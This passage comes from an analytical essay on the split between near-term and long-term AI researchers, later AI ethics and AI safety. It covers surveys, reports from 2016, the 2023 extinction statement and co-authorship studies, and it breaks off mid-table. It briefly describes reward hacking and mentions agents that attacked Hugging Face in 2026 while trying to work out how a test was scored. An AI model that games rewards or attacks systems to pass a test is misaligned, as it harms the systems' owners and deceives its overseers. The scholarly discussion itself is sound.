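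Seventy-seven per cent (78 in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43 per cent that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered every question, at least 19 per cent thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too distant to worry about. The two views are compatible because catastrophic risks need not come from AGI. One respondent wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Because of this overlap, a headline about the 77 per cent would mislead readers as easily as Etzioni's did.

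Field found that answers tended to follow two patterns. In the first, which he called "AI as controllable tool", people who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that anyone can turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned. These are recognisably the positions of Etzioni and Russell, respectively.

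But Field identified the patterns by linking any two answers with a correlation above 0.25, and links that weak do not divide people into two camps. For example, the correlation between thinking AGI too distant and thinking the risks overstated was 0.33, so one answer accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have combined parts of both views.

He also tested whether reading an argument would change people's minds. Each respondent rated nine statements, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*; an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies; a vivid account of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and, for comparison, a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents liked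 Russell's text best. Their concern rose slightly after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

Field took this as support for the idea that experts hold robust and distinct worldviews, but the test was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, he could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which would be a remarkable effect for a few minutes' reading. The result rules out mass conversion, but the texts could still have changed opinions modestly.

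Field attributes much of the scepticism to researchers not knowing the safety literature. He says in his abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but his table shows that 21 per cent is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. In the same table, 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, and the other 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The total share who had heard of it must therefore be higher than 37 per cent.

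Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, and less likely to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI (−0.30). But familiarity was almost unrelated to whether they thought researchers should be concerned (0.09). Even the stronger correlations do not show that ignorance causes doubt, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work. Field's sample included about ten safety researchers, enough to produce some of the pattern. People can also accept the idea without knowing the term, since 51 per cent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI.

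Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised tool in machine learning, were more likely to think AGI was too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude from this that people worry about AGI because they don't know enough machine learning, but that would be as unjustified as Field's own conclusion.

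## Near-term and long-term camps after 2016

The correlations Field found were too weak to sort researchers into two camps, but from 2016 onwards writers on AI policy regularly described two. One camp prioritised present systems and their harms, and the other prioritised far more capable future systems. The exchange over Etzioni's poll could plausibly have caused the division, or at least hardened it, because prominent people from each side argued in a widely read magazine just as the labels were spreading. Testing that idea requires knowing how divided researchers already were before Dafoe and Russell replied in November 2016, and what changed afterwards.

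### Two reports from autumn 2016

Etzioni and Brooks both sat on the 17-member panel that wrote the first report of AI100, a Stanford study. Russell criticised the study in 2019 for calling superhuman robots probably impossible. The panel drafted the report in February 2016, a month before Etzioni polled the Fellows, and published it on 1 September. Both dates for the report come from *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). Barbara Grosz chaired the committee that oversees the study, and Peter Stone chaired the panel.

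*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, reported that its panel had "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The word "imminent" makes this a claim about timing, and the panel was looking ahead only to 2030. The panel also gave a reason that bears on danger, that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to do so soon. Etzioni had made much the same objection in 2014. Two pages later the panel went further and called superhuman robots probably impossible, but gave no argument for this.

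Grosz and Stone wrote that the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a sober assessment by people central to the field. That is reasonable for a study of life in a North American city in 2030, but it means the panel's remarks on superintelligence reflect a decision about scope more than an inquiry into the subject. Its policy recommendations concerned other things: more technical expertise in government, fewer obstacles to research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects, and more money for studies of AI's impact on society.

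The White House report that Etzioni mentioned in his response to Dafoe and Russell, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 12 October 2016. In it, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". The Council expected general AI to be at least decades away, but its main argument did not depend on the date. It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, because the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems. It also wanted investment in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

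This is a better argument than the one Etzioni drew from his poll, since the Council could be wrong about the danger and still be right about policy. It works for measures that help whether or not the Council is right about the danger, such as testing a system before its release, but not for those that help only if machines come to plan better than people, such as research on an off switch that such a machine could not get around. The Council partly allowed for this by supporting long-term research, and it wrote that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quoted the passage eight days later, so people on the long-term side were following the government's position closely before Dafoe and Russell replied.

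The two reports share a reassuring tone, but they differ on superhuman machines. The Stanford panel doubted that such machines were possible, while the Council left the possibility open but chose not to base policy on it. Grosz and Stone credit the panel with helping to shape the White House's work, and the Council does cite the panel's report, though for its history of AI.

The Council also treated fairness and safety as related technical problems. It wrote that in both, engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and gather evidence that failures are unlikely. Readers in October 2016 would have had little reason to expect the two to become the concerns of rival communities.

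### Superintelligence worries as machine-learning problems

Some researchers had already acted on that resemblance. In June 2016, three months before Etzioni's article, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They restated worries like Russell's as problems on which machine-learning researchers could run experiments. They thought that people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Their main example was a robot that cleans an office:

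- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker than going round.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it stops looking.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, without asking a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
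- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase is an example of Russell's neglected variables that a laboratory can test. People can want the robot fixed without believing in superintelligence, so Ng's complaint that such work is unproductive is much weaker here. The same research is also useful to people who fear superintelligence, because a more capable system can find more ways to earn its reward without doing the job. In a far more serious case of the same kind, agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 while trying to work out how a test was scored.

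However, none of the five examples involves a robot that outwits the people trying to correct it, and that possibility is the part of Bostrom's argument that needs the most additional assumptions. A researcher could solve all five problems for a cleaning robot and still not know whether the solutions would work for a machine that planned better than its operators. "Concrete Problems" gave both sides problems they could work on together while still disagreeing about where the work would lead.

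### Presentists and futurists

Seth Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described the division in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 6 October. He wrote that one group of experts wanted action now because superintelligent computers, even if decades or centuries away, could cause an enormous catastrophe. The other group thought this fear speculative and premature, and preferred to work on existing and near-future AI. Baum argued that people did not have to choose, since some actions would address both near-term and long-term AI.

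Etzioni's article was sixteen days old by then, and Baum may have had it in mind. But Dafoe and Russell had not yet replied, so their exchange with Etzioni cannot have created the two groups. Baum also described people who were worried and still expected a long wait, so he avoided the mistake behind the headline on Etzioni's article.

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called people who call for attention to near-term AI "presentists" and those who call for attention to long-term AI "futurists". He thought their dispute was a poor use of everyone's attention and proposed dividing people instead into "intellectualists", who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Etzioni and Russell would both be societalists, since each was arguing about what AI would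 do to people.

Baum suggested three things that societalists could do together. They could change the field's social norms so that more AI researchers care about the effects of their work. They could support technical research that makes both near-term and long-term AI safer and more beneficial. "Concrete Problems" is a good example of the research he had in mind. They could also support policies that address both near-term and long-term AI.

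The proposal is attractive where one piece of work serves both groups, but helps little where they compete. A foundation with ten grants to award must still decide how many go to fairness in lending and how many to controlling machines that do not exist yet, and calling all the applicants societalists does not make that decision easier. Baum's new division between researchers could also start a quarrel with those who work from curiosity and do not see why anyone should disapprove of that.

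Baum later looked for common ground in the period between the near term and the long term. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum 2020) examines the hypothesis that medium-term AI is important by the standards of both presentists and futurists. It considers governance institutions, collective action, corporate AI development, and the military. Baum found some support for the hypothesis, though some cases were unclear.

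In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the future of AI at Cambridge, described the same division in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They wrote of "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", one dealing with immediate challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other with less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They argued that the two sets of issues were connected and that each community had good reasons to take the other's work seriously.

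Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh used the word "seemingly" because they were describing how the field looked to the people in it. They did not measure how often members of the two communities worked together or read each other's work. Researchers can feel strongly that they belong to separate groups even when their problems overlap, and two groups can get on well but have no use for each other's results.

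### Four dimensions in place of two labels

Carina Prunkl, of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, thought the labels were part of the problem. Their 2020 paper, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for several different things, sometimes within a single definition. In 2017, for example, Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already "grappling with", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. Suppose banks' present lending software deepens inequality over the next 40 years. By his definition, this is not quite a near-term issue, because the full effect has not arrived, and it is not a long-term one, because it requires no advanced AI.

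Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions that the labels run together:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study the systems of today or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study effects that are fairly certain and well understood or ones that are more speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether to study effects of every size or give priority to those that may be especially large.

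Each dimension is a matter of degree. Even if each of the four had only two settings, there would be 16 combinations, and "near-term" and "long-term" in their usual senses describe only two of them. Some combinations would be rare because the dimensions are related. For instance, someone who wants to study the largest possible effects will usually have to accept more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this tension between more certain problems and more extreme ones might be a central cause of the division.

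Prunkl and Whittlestone charted several research groups by the capabilities of the AI systems they studied and how far in the future the impacts lay. AI Now, a New York institute, studied the immediate effects of current systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford concentrated on effects far in the future, from systems at many levels of ability. The Cambridge centre where Whittlestone worked covered a wider range. She and Prunkl placed most of their own work among the medium- and long-term effects of fairly modest systems, such as how products that rely on large amounts of data change people's expectations of privacy. They thought researchers had neglected this area, partly because neither "near-term" nor "long-term" described it.

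People can hold the same position on the four dimensions for different reasons, which Prunkl and Whittlestone divided into moral and empirical ones. Some people choose to focus on current systems for moral reasons, because they think they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, or that the worst off should come first. Others do so for empirical reasons, because they expect progress to be slow or doubt that anyone can usefully prepare for machines that nobody understands.

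Researchers' reasons for working on near-term problems affect what would change their minds. For example, two researchers might both study bias in hiring software, one because she wants to help people who are badly off now and the other because she expects human-level AI to be a century away. When the survey forecast for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, the second would have had a reason to reconsider her priorities, but the first would have had almost none. An observer who knew only that both were in the "near-term camp" could not have predicted this.

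Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to say whether they meant capabilities or impacts when they used "near-term" and "long-term", to state the assumptions behind their priorities, and to try to understand other people's. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that people disagree partly because they misunderstand one another, and some disagreements become sharper once both sides have stated them clearly.

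### Etzioni and Bostrom on the four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone's main example of such a misunderstanding was Etzioni's article. They repeated Dafoe and Russell's objection that he had answered a claim about danger with a survey about dates. In their view, the two sides really differed over how important and tractable work on the danger was at the time. Both sides' public positions can be set out along the four dimensions.

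| Dimension | Etzioni | Bostrom, Dafoe and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Mainly programs that exist or are close | Machines far beyond human ability |
| Impacts | Mainly jobs, weapons, road deaths and medical errors in the coming years | The long-run future of humanity |
| Certainty | Wants data before treating a risk as pressing | Accept a good argument where nobody can have data yet |
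| Extremity | Gives weight to many ordinary harms and benefits | Give special weight to extinction |

Etzioni did not poll researchers directly on any row of the table. The date by which a researcher expects superintelligence may be one reason they prefer current systems or advanced ones, but it does not determine that choice, as Russell's own answer to the poll showed.

The two sides disagreed most about how much certainty was needed to justify research. Etzioni called risk assessment a statistical exercise, whereas Russell thought a convincing argument for a very small possibility was enough. Agreeing on timelines would not necessarily have resolved this. They were closer on impacts than the labels "near-term" and "long-term" imply, because Etzioni accepted that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, and Russell had argued that even household robots would need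 some grasp of human values.

One important disagreement does not fit in the table. Etzioni objected in 2014 that intelligence does not bring autonomy with it, which is a view about whether the danger exists. The four dimensions describe what people choose to study, so his objection belongs with the empirical beliefs underlying those choices. By reducing the dispute to importance and tractability, Prunkl and Whittlestone made Etzioni and Bostrom look closer than they were.

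### A symptom as much as a cause

Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that the idea of two opposed camps may lead researchers like Etzioni and Bostrom to make unfounded assumptions about each other, which prevent a more useful debate. This reverses the claim that the exchange hardened the division. On this view, the belief in camps came first and the misreading followed, so the exchange was at least as much a result of the division as a cause of it. It could have been both, if each misreading gave people another reason to believe in the camps.

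Prunkl and Whittlestone's evidence for this direction is also thin. They gave only one example, in which only Etzioni misreads anyone. They could also have cited Dafoe and Russell's accusation that Etzioni had set a trap. Etzioni's mistake also has a simpler explanation. He opened his article with alarming newspaper headlines, so he may have got his impression of Bostrom from the press rather than from any idea of a rival camp. Prunkl, like Dafoe, had a post at Bostrom's institute, which is relevant to her and Whittlestone's choice of Etzioni as their example of misunderstanding.

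### Cooperation without agreement on foundations

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in a 2021 paper, "Bridging the Gap", that the two sides could cooperate without first understanding each other fully. They summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021). They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for cases in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, two people can support the same law protecting an endangered species, one because she thinks animals have rights and the other because the species might one day yield a medicine.

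The Stanford panel's second recommendation is a suitable test for AI policy because both camps could support it without agreeing on which problem is worse. American laws on computer fraud and copyright left it unclear whether outside researchers could take apart a company's AI system to examine it, and the panel wanted to remove such obstacles. A researcher who studies discrimination would welcome the change because she could check lending software for bias. A researcher who fears superintelligence might welcome it because outside inspection would then be normal practice before systems became dangerous.

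Prunkl and Whittlestone ask people to state their assumptions openly, while Stix and Maas put more emphasis on setting them aside. Setting them aside saves time and avoids quarrels, but the resulting agreement may last only as long as both sides want the same thing. If the government could afford 20 inspectors, the two researchers would soon disagree about which systems to inspect.

The open letter of January 2015 was already an agreement of this kind, although nobody called it one. Bostrom and Etzioni both signed it, for quite different reasons. Their signatures helped establish the subject, but the two sides still argued in public in 2016.

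### The evidence for a hardening effect

It is unproven that the exchange hardened the division, and the chronology is evidence against its having had a large effect. In 2008 and 2009 the AAAI organised a study of AI's future, which later became the model for Stanford's AI100. Participants worked in separate groups, some on near-term developments and others on long-term possibilities, but this was still a division of labour within one project. By 2014 Lanier was complaining that talk of runaway machines distracted people from real problems. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who later co-founded the AI Now Institute, wrote in the *New York Times* that such worries were "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI. The first AI Now report, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite, grew out of a symposium held that July and had the phrase "in the Near-Term" in its title.

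Both sides therefore had their arguments before Etzioni published his poll. The exchange could still have made relations worse. Citations, changes of affiliation and testimony from the people involved would help to show that it did.

A citation study would measure how often researchers in each camp cited the other over several years before and after 2016. A fall after 2016 would not be enough to show that the exchange had an effect, because the share might already have been falling. If near-term researchers gave 12 per cent of their citations to long-term work in 2014, 10 per cent in 2015, 8 per cent in 2016 and 6 per cent in 2017, the share would have kept falling by two points a year, with no visible effect from the exchange. A sudden drop to 3 per cent in 2017 would be more suggestive, especially if the papers that no longer cited the other camp mentioned Etzioni, Dafoe or Russell. Baum,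 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Prunkl and Whittlestone, and Stix and Maas wrote conceptual papers and made no such measurements.

Prunkl and Whittlestone cited Etzioni's article as one of two examples of near-term researchers dismissing long-term concerns as overblown or distracting. The other was an October 2016 comment in *Nature* by Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had sat on the Stanford panel with Etzioni. They also cited Dafoe and Russell's reply. So at least two researchers still regarded the exchange as a good illustration of the division more than three years later, though this does not show that anyone chose different colleagues or problems because of it.

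Changes of affiliation would be stronger evidence if, soon after the exchange, researchers had stopped working with people on the other side or moved to an institute in one camp. Dafoe was already a research associate at Bostrom's institute when he replied to Etzioni. By 2018 he was publishing a research agenda from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was part of that institute, but his earlier interests explain this work better than the exchange does.

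The participants' remarks at the time do not suggest a break, since Etzioni apologised to Bostrom and answered his critics in a friendly tone. Russell's 2019 charge of tribalism was less conciliatory, but it would help to explain why Etzioni wrote his article, not what happened afterwards.

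## AI ethics and AI safety since 2023

In 2016 Etzioni, Brooks and Russell were all AI researchers, arguing about machines that most of them expected to be decades or centuries away. By 2023 several of the best-known people in machine learning were warning of human extinction, and the main objection came from scholars who study the harm that AI already does. Writers increasingly called the two communities AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety centres on reliability, alignment (getting systems to pursue what people intend) and catastrophic risk, while AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and present harms. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who leans towards the safety side, thought "long-term" had become a misleading label because many leading experts now expected the critical advance within ten years (Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

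The hostility between the AI ethics and AI safety communities predated the warnings. In November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson gave a talk on AI safety, which he had just begun to work on at OpenAI. He said that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

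### The extinction statement and its critics

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that lowering the chance of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. They included Hinton, Bengio, Peter Norvig, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hinton and Norvig had answered Etzioni's poll. Horvitz, a voice of restraint in 2015, also signed.

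Unlike the open letter of 2015, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was hard to sign without accepting that AI might cause extinction. But it contains no date, probability or policy, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign it. Its preamble says it is meant to make widely known that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously, a modest aim that a list of names can achieve.

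The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had a stronger headline than the statement it announced: "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had compared the priority that the two dangers deserve, not their size. The headline on Etzioni's poll had also gone further than the evidence, but it played down the risk.

Scholars who studied AI's present harms had already begun to object. Two weeks earlier, after Hinton spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that experts had been warning about existing AI for years and that those risks were "real and here now". On the day of the statement, a philosopher, an AI developer and a computer scientist published a direct reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023).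 They argued that if current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who had signed should shut down their data centres at once, but if the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict, harms already happening should come first.

The dilemma omits the case in Russell's asteroid example, a danger that is decades away but also takes decades to prepare for. Lazar and colleagues argued more persuasively that whatever a rogue AI might do, a malicious or reckless person with AI's help could probably do much sooner. Lanier had made the same point with his example of drones. They distrusted company heads who wanted to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". They accepted discussion of extreme future risks but did not want it to dominate, and they favoured institutions that could reduce present risks and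 take on new ones later.

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", was blunter. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied in July (Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). Connelly directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Price had been its academic director, so they were also defending their own institution's subject.

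Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested the risk people accept in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for a danger to the whole species. The median answer of 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is 500,000 times that limit. Even if respondents had exaggerated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be 500 times the limit.

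This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the danger without estimating it. It helps less in deciding how much attention the danger deserves, since a threshold of one in 10 million would include many speculative catastrophes, and nobody could prepare for all of them. Price and Connelly proposed listening to experts, but they acknowledged that by no means all leading AI scientists shared the concern.

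### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

Critics had complained of distraction since at least 2014. After 2023 they also tied the complaint to the interests of technology companies. To test it, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from press articles and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies turn public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
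2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to deny one of them. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Future of Life Institute, found no evidence that talk of extinction had increased investment. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm. They added that more investment could support work on both present and future problems. They also pointed out that many academics and others who did not share executives' interests had signed the extinction statement.

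Those are fair objections to the argument as they reconstructed it. But a critic doesn't need to show all four effects. It would be enough to show that public attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited and that concern about extinction takes up some of each. The suspicion that talk of extinction suits the industry is also hard to apply to the whole industry, since Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was among those who said that current problems deserved people's full attention.

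According to Häggström, any gain for AI safety is a loss for AI ethics if the total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, but warnings of extinction might also increase interest in the whole subject, and some of that interest could reach AI ethics. Suppose foundations spend $20 million a year on safety and $80 million on ethics, and the warnings then raise safety's share to 40 per cent. If the total stays at $100 million, ethics drops to $60 million. If the total grows to about $133 million, ethics still gets $80 million, and if it grows further, ethics gets more.

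There is little evidence about which of these happened. Häggström cites a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after that spring's warnings and found that they rose substantially. This counts against the fear that the warnings drew attention and resources away from AI ethics. But the warnings came soon after the release of GPT-4, which increased interest in AI in general, so attention to ethics might have risen by less or by more without them.

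AI ethics and AI safety are probably most likely to compete for lawmakers' time, because a parliament can debate only so many bills. A House of Lords committee judged the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it could not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, also objects that wealthy countries in the global North treat extinction as the most important risk while countries such as Kenya have already suffered from misinformation campaigns. More spending on AI ethics in London or San Francisco would not necessarily answer this objection.

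Several safety researchers have replied that work on present harms also reduces the larger danger. Brauner and Chan made this case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* in 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* had set out a version of it in 2022, arguing that the harm AI does to societies now may leave them less able to deal with other existential risks. In Price and Connelly's example, programs designed to be addictive may worsen people's mental health and so make every other threat harder to handle. The reply shows that the two concerns can support each other, but not that people who fund research or write laws treat them that way.

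Much of the disagreement about distraction is still about whether the danger exists. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, all time spent on it is wasted, and showing this does not require measuring funding. Häggström complained that scholars of AI ethics rarely explain why they consider the danger negligible. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute did give a reason in 2024, when she told *El País* that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. She was rejecting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, or at least its practical importance, so part of the argument had returned to where it was in 2014.

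### Three experiments on public concern

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments between February and June 2024 (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Some participants saw no headlines. The others read five headlines with short lead texts, all on one subject: existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

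Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines affected the average rating.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 in the US) | Study 2 (1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK) | Study 3 (4,800 in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
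| Capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

In all groups, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, and mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harm. The exception was Study 2, where worry about immediate harm fell by 0.42 points. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (*P* = 0.051). They found no such fall in the larger Study 3, and its published *P*-value suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The change in design may be partly responsible, since participants rated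 one statement of each kind in Study 2 and all of them in Study 3.

The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich news release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The design also makes a finding of no distraction more likely. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas an editor with one free page has to choose. The comparison group read nothing about AI, so existential headlines could raise concern about AI in general and hide some distraction. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about bias would measure the effect of a newspaper's choice of story. The participants were also ordinary internet users who read a few headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, treats the experiments as evidence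 against simple distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

Campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that the public becomes more concerned when it hears about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health than when it hears about extinction. The researchers worked for campaign and policy organisations that wanted to mobilise people, not play down the danger.

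### Who writes papers with whom

In December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller published a study of the division between AI safety and AI ethics, based on the co-authorship of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 (Roytburg and Miller, 2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*). They reported that 83.1 per cent of co-author links stay within one field, and that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields.

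A small example shows what the two figures measure. Ana, Ben and Cora work on safety, and Dan, Eve and Finn work on ethics. Each has written papers with both colleagues in their own field, which makes six links, and a paper by Cora and Dan adds a seventh. Six of the seven links, or 86 per cent, are within a field. If two large groups of equal size chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about 50 per cent. Every chain of co-authors from safety to ethics passes through Cora and Dan, so these two carry all the bridging connections, and losing either would leave the fields unconnected.

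To sort the papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either field. A paper that matched keywords from only one list was "pure", and any other was "mixed". They sorted authors the same way, by combining their papers' scores, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers for the analysis of links. Of these, 27 per cent were pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed.

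Half the field's regular authors are classed as mixed, so it doesn't look like two completely separate communities, but it is easy to be classed that way. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so someone who uses both words about the same lending program counts as mixed without having worked in both communities. The safety list also includes "jailbreaking", "honesty" and "validation", so an author classed as purely safety may have no interest in human extinction.

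The mixed authors also make the 83.1 per cent difficult to interpret. Roytburg and Miller reported that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links were with other safety authors, and that 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors. For every 100 links within safety, those percentages imply 36 links between the fields and 77 within ethics. The share within a field is then

(100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1 per cent

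which is exactly the published figure. The calculation therefore has only two groups in it, with no separate place for mixed authors. Yet Roytburg and Miller can't simply have left them out. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written one together. If the links come from the same set of papers, every link between the fields must involve a mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side, and they do not explain how they did so. Their statement that four out of five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one field does not follow.

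The method also exaggerates the separation somewhat, because co-authors get part of their labels from the paper they share. If a fairness researcher joins a safety team for two papers, the method may label her a safety author because of those papers, and her links with the team then count as links within safety. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but this comparison can't reveal the problem. Researchers in the two fields probably do work mostly with others in their own field, but the true share could be well below 83 per cent.

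The claim about bridging connections is weaker. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute these connections to 5 per cent of papers, but their results concern the 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors. Those authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the same share of authors still lay on 86.4 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected people, who would link almost any two groups in the network.

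They also found that 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors. This complicates the picture of two camps, since ethics authors seem to be poorly connected to each other as well as separate from safety authors.

Roytburg and Miller studied papers from 2020 onward, so their results can't show what the 2016 exchange caused. They also combined all the years, so the results can't show whether the fields moved apart after the extinction statement.

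### Four strategies for handling the divide

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers wrote about each other's field, rather than co-authorship. Their paper, which first appeared in March 2026, described four ways of handling the divide and sorted 3,536 papers among them, about half from each field (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*).

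| Strategy | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
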